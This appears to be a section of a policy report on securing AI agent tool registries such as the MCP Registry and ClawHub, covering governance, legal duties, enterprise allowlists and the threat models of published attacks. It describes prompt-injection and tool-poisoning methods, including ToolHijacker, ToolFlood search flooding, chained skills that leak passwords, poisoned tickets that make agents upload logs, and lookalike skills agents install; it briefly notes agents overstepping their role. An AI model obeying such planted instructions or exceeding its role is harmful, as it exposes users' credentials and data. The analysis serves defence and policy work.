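The project's legal home is LF Projects, LLC, a company set up by the Linux Foundation, which must approve changes to the governance rules. MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), its top-tier members at launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation had 305 member organisations.

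The foundation has money but little direct control over the registry. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the move and said that the foundation's board would decide budgets, membership and new projects, while each project would keep control of its technical direction and daily operations. The board could offer to pay for moderators, but the MCP project would decide how to use them.

### How the group makes decisions

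Suppose a member of the working group wants the registry to scan every package before listing it. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Working and Interest Groups*, the proposal would go through up to three stages:

1. The member announces the proposal with a deadline, at least ten days away for a significant change. If no member objects by then, the group has accepted it.
2. A member can block the proposal with a written objection, but must suggest an alternative or explain what would resolve the problem. The group then votes. Half the active members make a quorum, and a simple majority is enough unless the proposal changes the group's scope.
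3. If the vote doesn't settle the matter, the core maintainers choose one of their number to resolve it. That person should not share an employer with anyone in the dispute.

With four active members, two make a quorum, so two people could pass a routine proposal. Outsiders can at least attend the group's meetings and read the notes.

The charter puts moderation tools within the group's scope, so the group could probably approve a scan of package files by itself. Running server code is outside that scope, so a check that tried to start every server, as Afsar did with 400, would probably need the core maintainers' approval.

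Publishers who think the maintainers wrongly removed a server have a simpler but weaker form of appeal. Under Model Context Protocol's policy, they can open a GitHub issue explaining why the server does not meet the criteria for removal. The policy sets no deadline for a reply and does not specify who decides the appeal, so it may be the same person who removed the server. The working group's rules for resolving disputes cover technical disagreements and do not mention takedowns.

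The registry's charter and policies mention no dedicated moderation staff. In the 2025 GitHub discussion *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a respondent suggested relying on community reports or finding a vendor to help.

Even a well-designed system would need more moderation time than the working group's leads have committed. The two leads each commit to two or three hours a week for all their duties, or four to six hours in total. Checking the alarms from the good scanner in the earlier example would take more than ten hours a week. The leads may well work longer than they commit to, but none of the seven work items in the group's charter is about moderation, and none of its six measures of success covers how many malicious servers get in or how quickly someone removes them.

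### What the terms promise

The official registry's terms of service protect its operator from most claims. The version that took effect on 2 September 2025 offers the registry "as is", does not guarantee that it is accurate or safe, and disclaims responsibility for every server listed in it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). California law governs the terms, but they never identify the company or person that "we" refers to. They also predate MCP's move to the foundation. Someone harmed by a listed server would have to find out whom to sue before they could challenge the disclaimer.

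Anthropic's directory is a commercial counterpart, with terms written for publishers. The table compares the two.

| Matter | Official MCP Registry | Anthropic's directory |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's promises | Accurate information, no malware, no false claim of affiliation | Accurate information, necessary rights, compliance with the law and Anthropic's policy, an accurate privacy policy if the tool collects personal data |
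| Security flaws found later | No specific duty on the publisher | Publisher must accept reports and investigate them with reasonable care |
| Claims over a harmful tool | Operator disclaims responsibility | Publisher must cover claims against Anthropic |
| Monitoring | Operator may monitor use | Anthropic may test tools but has no duty to monitor them |
| Removal | On the grounds in the moderation policy | At any time and for any reason |

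Anthropic's terms require more of publishers, particularly that they deal with reports of security flaws. But the publisher's promise to cover claims protects Anthropic rather than the user, and it is worth little if the publisher has no money or gave a false name. Anthropic can also change the terms without notice, and a publisher who keeps a tool listed accepts the new version.

Courts do not always enforce disclaimers in full, especially against consumers, but both sets of terms leave the user to decide whether a tool is safe. The official registry's operator sensibly recommends evaluating each server before use, but the experiment by Song and colleagues suggests that few users could do so successfully.

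Users may not realise that the choice is theirs. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, warn that people may take a listing in the official registry as proof that somebody has vetted the server. Their example is two packages on PyPI called `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`, neither of which came from Slack. The registry's terms forbid other sites from claiming a partnership with it, which may prevent some confusion, but users can still assume that a listed server has been vetted.

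### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to online intermediaries of all sizes since February 2024. Under Article 16, a service that stores content for its users must let anyone report illegal content electronically. A report should give the exact location of the content and explain why it is illegal. If the report makes clear that the content is illegal, the operator counts as knowing about it and can become liable unless it acts quickly. Article 8 rules out a general duty to monitor content, so the law doesn't require a registry to scan every tool for malware.

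The Act also requires an operator that removes content to tell the publisher why, and requires all but small platforms to offer a free way to complain about the decision. These protections go further than those promised in the official registry's appeal process.

Article 30 covers marketplaces where consumers can make contracts with traders, meaning people or companies acting for business purposes. Before letting a trader use the marketplace, the operator must collect the trader's name, address, contact details, proof of identity, payment details and any trade registration number. The operator must also make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable. Small companies that run marketplaces are exempt.

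It is unclear whether the Act covers the official MCP Registry. The registry stores entries for publishers and shows them to the public, which fits the definition of an online platform. But the Act applies to services normally provided for payment, and the registry charges no fees and carries no advertising. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that the payment need not come from the user, but the registry may still fall outside the Act because it has no obvious source of payment. Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories are parts of commercial products, so Article 16 more plausibly applies to them.

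Article 30 is a poor fit for most free tools. A hobbyist who shares a skill is not a trader, and downloading it may not create the kind of contract the article covers. A company that offers a free connector to its paid service is a trader, but its customers may sign the contract on its website rather than in the directory.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the security of software and connected devices sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU. Manufacturers must assess the risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security fixes for a support period that is normally at least five years. As adopted, the Act takes effect in stages:

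- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, followed by a fuller report within 72 hours.
- From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must meet the Act's other main requirements. The article on open-source stewards applies from the same date.

Whether a tool falls under the Act depends mainly on why the publisher offers it. Alice's weather server is probably exempt if she wrote it as a hobby and makes no money from it. If a company gives away a local server to help sell a subscription, the server is probably covered, because the Act treats free software as commercial when the maker uses it to earn money from other services.

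Whether the Act covers a tool also depends on the tool's form. The Act defines software as computer code, so a skill with a Python script could count, but a skill written entirely in English might not, even though an agent can follow its instructions much as it would run a program. The Act covers remote processing that a product needs to work, but generally not a standalone web service, so many of the remote servers in the official registry may not be covered.

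Registries are partly exempt. Under the Act's preamble, hosting software in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially. The official MCP Registry is even less likely to count as a distributor because it hosts only metadata.

An open-source steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some problems, but they do not face fines under the Act. LF Projects could plausibly be a steward for MCP's software kits, which companies build into their products. That would not make it responsible for strangers' servers. It is doubtful that LF Projects would be a steward even for the registry's own software, because the working group develops it only for the official site and does not intend others to deploy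 it.

No authority appears to have said whether either Act covers a free tool registry or an agent skill. Even if both Acts applied, they would probably do more about careless publishers than malicious ones. A company with a reputation and European customers has reason to report a vulnerability within 24 hours, while the person behind hightower6eu did not.

### How employers narrow the choice

An employer can limit staff to a short list of tools instead of letting them choose among thousands published by strangers. At the registry's launch, Model Context Protocol (2025) expected companies with strict requirements to run private subregistries that drew on the official data. The project shares the format for these subregistries but doesn't promise software to run them, so companies have to build or buy it.

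Errico and colleagues recommend that security staff review a server's code, the packages it depends on and its handling of data before adding it to a private registry. They would approve one exact version and repeat the review for every update. Suppose an employee wants to use Alice's weather server. The company could enforce its decision like this:

1. The security team approves version 1.0.1 and adds it to the private registry.
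2. An administrator sets the company's copy of the host to use that registry and locks the setting.
3. When the host starts, it compares each server in its configuration with the approved list and refuses to start any other server.
4. A gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its servers, checks each tool call against an allowlist for the employee's role. If the agent calls a tool that is not on the list, the gateway blocks the call and tells the user that the tool needs approval.

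The check on individual tools is useful because even a trustworthy server can offer more tools than an employee needs. Errico and colleagues report that GitHub's official MCP server had over 90 tools, including one that deletes files. They also found that almost all hosts automatically enabled new tools when a server added them. An administrator can use a gateway to allow the tools that read a project and block the ones that delete its files.

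If the host compares only server names, an employee or a malicious script could still get past this system by putting a different program under an approved name. Comparing the full start-up command or web address is safer. An entry that approves the "latest" version in effect approves every future version, including a malicious one. Pinning the entry to a specific version fixes this for local servers but not for remote ones.

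The list also works only in programs that check it. An employee could start a server from the terminal or install a personal agent such as OpenClaw on a work laptop. Errico and colleagues therefore want companies to block direct installation from npm, PyPI and public catalogues, and to run approved servers in isolated containers. A list of MCP servers also doesn't cover skills, which can arrive as ordinary text files in a shared project.

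Even approved tools can be dangerous together. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup skill that copies passwords and keys to a shared folder and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. Each has a legitimate purpose, but an attacker who controls a web page the agent reads could get the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill, publishing the passwords and keys.

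This problem may be uncommon. The team scanned 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories, found two such combinations, and demonstrated an attack on each. In one, a skill that retrieved past conversations could pass them to a skill that sent Slack messages. The scanner may have missed others. A company with 100 approved skills would have 4,950 possible pairs, too many for its staff to check by hand.

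Errico works for Vanta, Ngiam for MintMCP and Sojan for Darktrace, companies that sell compliance, agent-management or security products. Their paper explains the controls but does not test how many attacks a private registry stops or how often employees get around one. The logic is still sound for attacks like ClawHavoc, which relied on people choosing unfamiliar tools. A person or small business without security staff can't easily copy the arrangement, but they could use a catalogue somebody else has vetted.

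### A neutral common marketplace

A neutral body such as the Agentic AI Foundation could help those users by running a reviewed marketplace. A developer could go through review once instead of separately for OpenAI, Anthropic and Docker, and a takedown would not have to spread through several catalogues. The foundation's members could fund reviewers, and its board can approve new projects, so the marketplace could be separate from the official registry, which could stay permissive.

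The main obstacle is that several members would be paying for a competitor to their own catalogues. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, were founding top-tier members, and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, joined in 2026. Even if they agreed, a single marketplace would have great power over small developers, and a mistake by its reviewers would affect everyone who relied on it. It would also have to filter tools the same way for users with very different needs.

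### Shared screening

A less ambitious proposal is for catalogues to stay separate but share their scan results and takedowns. A catalogue that found a malicious skill could warn the others the same day. A participant in the 2025 GitHub discussion suggested keeping malicious entries on record so that people can't resubmit them. That would take little work compared with human review.

Shared screening could also help developers fix honest mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues used their scanner to recommend changes for 55 findings in popular skills. In 47 cases, the changes stopped the team's own attack in every trial and left the skill's legitimate function working.

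But catalogues would have to agree on what counts as a bad result. On a benchmark of 556 skills, the scanner by Gandhi and colleagues caught 95.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the others. SkillSieve, another scanner, wrongly flagged 0.6% but caught 55.4%. A bank might prefer the first scanner and a hobbyists' directory the second. If every catalogue relied on the same scanner, an attacker who got past it would get into all of them, and one false alarm could remove an honest developer from all of them.

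Sharing evidence would avoid some of this. A catalogue could pass on the suspicious file, why the scanner flagged it and whether a person had confirmed the finding, and let the receiving catalogue decide what to do. Confirmed malware is the best place to start, because catalogues have less reason to disagree about it.

### Verified publishers

Registries could also require publishers to prove who they are, as OpenAI does. This would make it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban, and it would give police and victims a lead on who was responsible. It could also considerably reduce mass uploads, since free accounts helped make ClawHavoc so cheap.

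Identity verification would do less against an attacker who uses a stolen identity or already has an established account, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did. It would also create problems for honest developers, some of whom publish under a pseudonym because of their employer or government. A volunteer registry that collected passports would have to protect those documents from theft.

A registry could limit these drawbacks by verifying only publishers whose tools handle money, passwords or private messages. It could also show users a pseudonym while a specialist company holds the publisher's real name. Sensitive tools are hard to identify, however, because a puppet attack can come from a server that appears only to report the weather.

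### Liability

Making publishers or catalogue operators pay for the harm their tools cause would give them a stronger reason to prevent it. The case for liability is strongest for large commercial platforms, which choose what to list, can afford insurance and can spread the cost of an attack across all their customers. At the moment, if a platform recommends a connector that turns out to be malicious, it can leave the user with most of the loss.

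The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data without proving the maker was negligent. It exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business, and it does not clearly cover stolen passwords or money, the main targets of the attacks on ClawHub and skills.sh.

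If lawmakers went further and applied the same liability to every catalogue, the official registry might have to close, because its four-person working group could not read every entry and its operator earns nothing from them. Commercial platforms might accept tools only from large companies. A narrower rule would make an operator liable if it ignored a credible report or told users it had checked something when it had not. Volunteers could comply by answering reports and labelling their entries honestly, although answering reports would take more staff time than the official registry now promises.

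## Why open publishing decides how serious the threat is

Stricter review, verified publishers and liability would all make it harder for strangers to publish tools. How much safer that would make agents depends on how many attacks need a stranger's tool. Papers that present new attacks seldom address this. They usually assume open publishing in the threat model, a short passage that sets out what the attacker knows and can do, and then measure how well the attack works under that assumption.

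### What four papers let the attacker publish

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolHijacker, an attack in which the attacker writes a tool's name and description so that an agent picks it over legitimate tools for the same task. The attacker "develops a malicious tool and disseminates it through an open platform" that the agent can reach, but can't see the agent's other tools or query its model. The attacker needs only one malicious tool for each kind of task. In a test catalogue with 199 legitimate tools, GPT-4o chose the malicious one 96% of the time.

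Shi and colleagues say an attacker could realistically publish such a tool. They name three platforms, Apify, MCP.so and PulseMCP, and cite earlier studies that assumed the same thing. But that assumption isn't evidence, and the experiments don't test whether an attacker could publish the tool, because the researchers added it to the catalogue themselves.

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines malicious code in tools. The researchers used language models to produce about 7,000 malicious tools, most of them by adding harmful code to real ones. Existing scanners missed many of these and also flagged honest tools. In the researchers' account, an attack succeeds if users install the tool, the agent selects it and its code does harm. They don't include getting listed as a condition, and say the attacker uploads the tool to mcpservers.org, MCP.so or skillsmp. Their evidence is the size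 of these sites, such as the more than 20,000 tools on MCP.so. A large catalogue must accept many submissions, but its size doesn't show how many it refuses. The test server that Song and colleagues got onto MCP.so is better evidence, though it was only one server.

In *TRUSTDESC*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that rewrites each tool's description from its code. They assume that an attacker can publish misleading descriptions on public tool hubs and "induce users to install these tools". They focus on descriptions because, they say, attackers rarely put malicious code in tools, which is hard to reconcile with postmark-mcp, where the harm came from the code.

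*ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) assumes the most powerful attacker and is the most explicit about that assumption. The attacker can publish tools "up to the order of hundreds" in open catalogues, five of which the paper names. It argues that these catalogues require little more than a free account or a cheap domain, set no limit on entries and mostly deal with abuse after it happens. This is a fair description of the official MCP Registry, but it fits the GPT Store less well because OpenAI reviewed at least some GPTs.

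| Paper | What the attacker publishes | How many | Where | Evidence that this is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | A tool with a manipulative name and description | One per task | Open platforms such as MCP.so | Names of platforms; earlier papers |
| Hu and colleagues | A tool with malicious code | No stated limit | mcpservers.org, MCP.so, skillsmp | Size of the platforms |
| Ye and colleagues | A tool with a false or manipulative description | No stated limit | Public tool hubs | Examples of hubs |
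| Jawad and Brunel | Names and descriptions of many tools | Up to hundreds | Official MCP Registry, Smithery, Glama, MCP.so, GPT Store | The catalogues' publishing rules |

### What ToolFlood shows

An agent with thousands of tools available can't give the model every description, so a search step first picks a few, five in most of these tests. ToolHijacker tries to get one malicious tool into that group and make the model choose it. ToolFlood instead fills every place with the attacker's tools, leaving the model no legitimate tool to choose.

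The main test used a catalogue of 11,759 tools. Jawad and Brunel added an average of 145 tools tailored to likely requests, about 1.2% of the catalogue, and these took all five places for 91% of requests. The model then picked one of the attacker's tools for about 95% of requests, and the rate differed little between three OpenAI models. When they instead added 200 tools without tailoring them, the model picked one at most 1% of the time.

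Those 145 tools covered only one kind of request, such as checking email addresses or planning routes. The paper averages its results over ten kinds, so an attacker who wanted all ten would need roughly ten times as many tools. Smaller attacks also worked, but it is unclear how well. The paper gives a 93% success rate for 30 added tools in one set of results, but its figures for individual tasks average 79%, apparently under the same conditions.

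In these tests, an attack succeeds when the model picks the attacker's tool. The added tools did nothing, so the measured harm is that the user's task fails, not that anyone lost data.

Every tool in the test catalogue was available to the agent as soon as the researchers added it, and this difference from real registries matters more than any of these numbers. The official MCP Registry holds no tool descriptions to search, and someone normally has to install a server before its tools reach the model. ToolFlood therefore applies best to an agent that searches an open catalogue by itself and uses whatever it finds. Jawad and Brunel exclude vetted company catalogues from their claims because an attacker there would also need, for example, control of a trusted publisher's account.

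Their tests of defences show that the threat depends heavily on how hard it is to get an account. With 100 added tools, all from one publisher, and no defence, the attack succeeded 85% of the time. A filter that looks for injected instructions changed nothing, because the descriptions contained none. Ranking tools partly by their publisher's reputation reduced the rate to 69%. Allowing each publisher at most two of the five places reduced it to 41% and stopped the attacker from filling all five, but three accounts would be enough to fill them again. The limit works only if accounts are hard to get, which they are not in a catalogue that accepts any free GitHub account.

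### Risk as a product

The three claims in the open-publishing premise each correspond to a probability, and the risk from one malicious tool is their product:

risk = chance of listing × chance that someone finds and installs it × chance of harm once installed

Suppose 10,000 people are looking for a weather tool, and Mallory submits a malicious one. These numbers are only illustrative:

1. In an open registry, she has a 90% chance of getting it listed.
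2. Each person has a 1% chance of installing it if it is listed.
3. Each installation has a 20% chance of leading to harm.

The product is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0018, so the expected number of victims is 18. If a review cut the chance of listing to 10% and changed nothing else, the expected number would fall to 2.

But a review may also make people less wary. Most participants in the study by Song and colleagues said the same of verified icons. If people were twice as likely to install a tool because it had passed a review, the expected number of victims would be four. That is still far fewer than 18, but misplaced trust would account for half of them.

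One paper's success rate can't stand for the whole risk, because each paper measures only part of the formula. Shi and colleagues, like Jawad and Brunel, measure whether a model picks a tool that is already available to it. Hu and colleagues measure whether malicious code works and whether scanners detect it. Their rates come from different tools, models and catalogues, so multiplying them would give a meaningless number. Even with a 95% success rate at one stage, the overall risk can still be very small if hardly any malicious tools reach that stage.

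### Twenty free attempts

A review that stops 90% of malicious submissions is strong against a single attempt, but an attacker who can try many times will probably get one through. Suppose an attacker can try 20 times for free, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through. The chance that the review stops all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 88%.

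The table repeats this illustrative calculation for stricter reviews. The last column uses 354 attempts, the number of malicious skills that one account published on ClawHub in early 2026.

| Share of malicious submissions the review stops | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 354 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 30% |

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. If Mallory submits 20 copies of one tool and a scanner applies the same rule to each, they will all pass or all fail, so her chance of getting at least one listed stays at 10%. The expected number of listings is two in either case, but with identical copies she usually gets none and occasionally gets all 20. A reviewer who recognises one bad tool may also check the publisher's other submissions and ban the account, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

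Other kinds of dependence help the attacker, who can learn from each rejection. A registry can't remove this advantage just by adding scanners, because scanners can share blind spots, and an attacker who finds a type of tool that they all miss can use it again. For *After the Party*, a study of ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two people with software security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They estimated that the reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed. A flag meant only that a skill deserved a closer look, and the estimate applies to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, not to ClawHub as a whole.

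The cost of an attempt matters as much as its chance of success. Hu and colleagues spent between 1.3 and 3.3 cents on each working malicious tool using commercial models. If a review stops 90% of attempts, an attacker needs ten on average to get one tool listed. Those ten would cost at most 33 cents, plus the time to open a free account. If every attempt required a new verified identity that cost $100 to steal or set up, the average cost would be $1,000.

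The attack pays when the expected proceeds from one listed tool exceed the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of passing. At 33 cents, almost any stolen password would cover the cost. At $1,000, a criminal would have to expect a fair number of victims or a few valuable ones. That would not deter everyone, since the malware in the ClawHavoc campaign rented for $500 to $1,000 a month, which means at least some criminals invest that much in an attack. But a $1,000 cost would probably end casual attempts and make mass uploads expensive.

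Anthropic's limit of 10 plugin submissions a day would also slow an attacker down. It would delay 20 attempts by only a day or so, but 354 would take over five weeks, which would give reviewers a much better chance of noticing the pattern.

### What remains if strangers cannot publish

If every tool registry stopped accepting tools from unknown publishers, some attacks would become much harder, while others would hardly change. Two classifications help separate them. Errico and colleagues distinguish attackers who plant text in data that an agent reads, attackers who distribute or compromise tools, and agents that cause harm by overstepping their role without any attacker. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats in five groups, only one of which covers identity and the supply of tools. However, it groups threats by the kind of fix they require, so the groups don't correspond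 neatly to what an attacker has to publish, and the number of groups doesn't measure how often each attack happens.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Effect of closing registries to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding search results | Many listings | Shrinks most |
| Impersonating a known tool | One listing under a misleading name | Shrinks, but fake websites and code repositories remain |
| Poisoned description or malicious code from a new publisher | One listing | Shrinks to publishers who pass the checks |
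| Rug pull | A tool that users already accept | Shrinks, but accepted publishers can still do it |
| Hijacked publisher | A trusted publisher's account or release system | Remains |
| Poisoned content | A way to put text where the agent will read it | Remains |
| Flaw in an honest tool | Knowledge of the flaw | Remains |
| Agent oversteps its role | No attacker | Remains |

Flooding depends on open publishing more than any other attack in the table does, because it needs dozens of listings while the others need at most one. A registry could weaken flooding without reviewing any tools, by limiting how many each publisher can list and making new accounts harder to create.

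Impersonation would shrink less, because agents also fetch things from outside tool registries. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a user names a project and the model gets its address wrong. An attacker who registered that address in advance then gets the visit. In tests, coding assistants fetched the researchers' own GitHub repository instead of the real one in 7 to 20 of every 20 runs, depending on the product. Closing tool registries would not stop this, because GitHub has to let strangers publish in order to be useful.

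An attacker who hijacks a publisher gains that publisher's permission to publish. Jawad and Brunel recount two attacks on npm, where many MCP servers keep their code. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under their real owners' names. In May 2026 attackers took over the release system of TanStack, a set of tools for web developers, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, with valid records of where they came from. Jawad and Brunel note that these cases show such hijackings are possible, not that they are common. If registries shut strangers out, trusted accounts would become more valuable to steal.

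Attackers can use poisoned content without publishing a tool. In Errico and colleagues' example, a customer writes a support ticket that asks for all the company's logs "to help debug" a problem and gives an address to send them to. The company's agent reads the ticket through a legitimate tool, fetches the logs through another and uploads them. Shen and colleagues describe a similar attack in which a malicious file in a public GitHub project led a developer's assistant to take data from private projects.

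Honest developers also make mistakes that no publishing rule would catch. A bug in the MCP server of Asana, a project management software company, exposed some customers' data to others. A flaw in mcp-remote, a program with over 437,000 downloads that connects agents to remote servers, let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine. That case belongs partly in both halves of the table, because the program wasn't malicious but the attacker still needed the victim to connect to a hostile server. That would have been less likely if registries had listed fewer servers from strangers.

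Even the manipulation of tool descriptions would not disappear entirely, because established companies also compete to have agents use their tools. Ye and colleagues compare two real servers that fetch programming documentation, Context7 and exa-mcp-server. In its tool description, Exa promises the "highest quality" results and strongly encourages the model to use the tool for any task involving code. The researchers report that a model may use Exa's tool even when the user has asked for Context7. This can happen without malice, and a publisher who has passed every identity check can still write any description the catalogue allows.

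### Listing is not installing

A sceptic could accept that strangers can easily publish tools and still think the danger is small. Most people give their agent a few tools that they chose for a reason, such as the official server of a service they already pay for. An agent with six tools doesn't need to search a catalogue, so flooding the catalogue doesn't affect it. Hundreds of malicious listings that nobody installs are a nuisance mainly to moderators and to researchers who count them.

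Download counts on ClawHub partly support this view. In June 2026, Xiong and Zhang found 65,175 skills there, with a total of 62.3 million downloads. The most popular 1% of skills had 21% of the downloads, and the top 10% had 47%. A new skill therefore has to compete with established ones that already get much of the attention.

But the unpopular half of ClawHub still accounted for 19% of downloads, or about 360 per skill. An attacker who steals passwords doesn't need a popular skill if a few dozen of those downloads are real. That is as uncertain here as it was for the malicious skills in ClawHavoc, so the download counts can't show which side is right.

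Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how many tools a typical person's agent has. Noma found that a typical enterprise has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents, which suggests that large companies use more than a few chosen tools, though a company's total may be spread across many agents.

A stronger reply to the sceptic is that search rankings can give a new tool attention it hasn't earned. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested this on copies of 100 popular ClawHub skills. They added a short passage to each copy's text and ranked the altered copy against the 20 leading skills in its category. When they tuned the passage to the search model, the altered copy reached the top three 56% of the time, compared with about 15% for a random position. When they tuned it to a different model, the copy did no better than chance in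 two of the four tests and only somewhat better in the others. An attacker therefore gains a lot from being able to test against the registry's search model.

ClawHub's ranking also counts downloads, which should help protect established skills, but tests by Saha and colleagues suggest that a lack of downloads is a weak barrier. In the formula they used to imitate the ranking, each tenfold increase in downloads adds roughly the same amount to a skill's score, so the first few hundred matter much more than the next few thousand. Altered skills with an average number of downloads beat the comparison skill in 74% of cases. Altered skills with no downloads beat newly published skills 94% of the time at launch and 40% of the time an hour later, once the other skills had collected some downloads. The tests were calculations on copied data, not attacks on the live site.

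### Agents that choose their own tools

The sceptic assumes that a person decides which tools to install. If the agent decides, a malicious tool may only need to rank high in the search results to be installed.

A skill's description can fairly easily influence whether an agent picks it. Saha and colleagues had four models choose between pairs of skills that did the same thing and differed only in their descriptions. The models picked the skill with the altered description 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if wording made no difference. The same wording might also sway people, but the study did not test them.

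Spira and colleagues went further and let agents carry out the installation. They asked OpenClaw and two similar assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, to install skills by name. The assistants fetched the researchers' lookalike skill in 8 to 10 of every 10 runs. Overall, the assistants followed the skill's hidden instructions in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the assistant, the model and the type of attack. The researchers chose names that models tend to get wrong, so the rates are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary request would go wrong. The user had also asked for a skill to be installed, so the agent chose the wrong skill but did not decide on its own to install one.

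Some systems let the agent decide whether it needs a tool. *SkillNet* (2026) describes an add-on for OpenClaw that searches a collection of skills whenever the user sets a complex or unfamiliar task, then downloads the matches and reads their instructions. A test task in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) tells an agent to search ClawHub for security skills, rank the top five by downloads and install the three most relevant. An attacker who can inflate a skill's download count could get it into the top five. By contrast, *CLI-Anything* (2026) describes its own tool catalogue as "still partly human-facing" and leaves search by agents to the next version.

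These examples show that agents can find and install tools by themselves and that developers want them to, but not how often agents do this. No registry appears to publish the share of its installs that agents start without a person choosing the tool, and the download counters on ClawHub and skills.sh don't separate those installs from the ones people choose.

Agents could account for most malicious installs even if they make only a small share of the choices. Suppose people and agents search for a certain kind of tool 10,000 times, and agents make the choice in 5% of cases. If people pick the malicious tool 1% of the time, their 9,500 searches lead to 95 installs. If agents pick it 80% of the time because it ranks first and has a persuasive description, their 500 searches lead to 400 installs, about four fifths of the total. If agents made only one choice in a thousand, they would add 8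 installs to about 100 by people, and the sceptic would be mostly right. Registries could find out which situation they are in by recording whether a person or an agent chose each tool.
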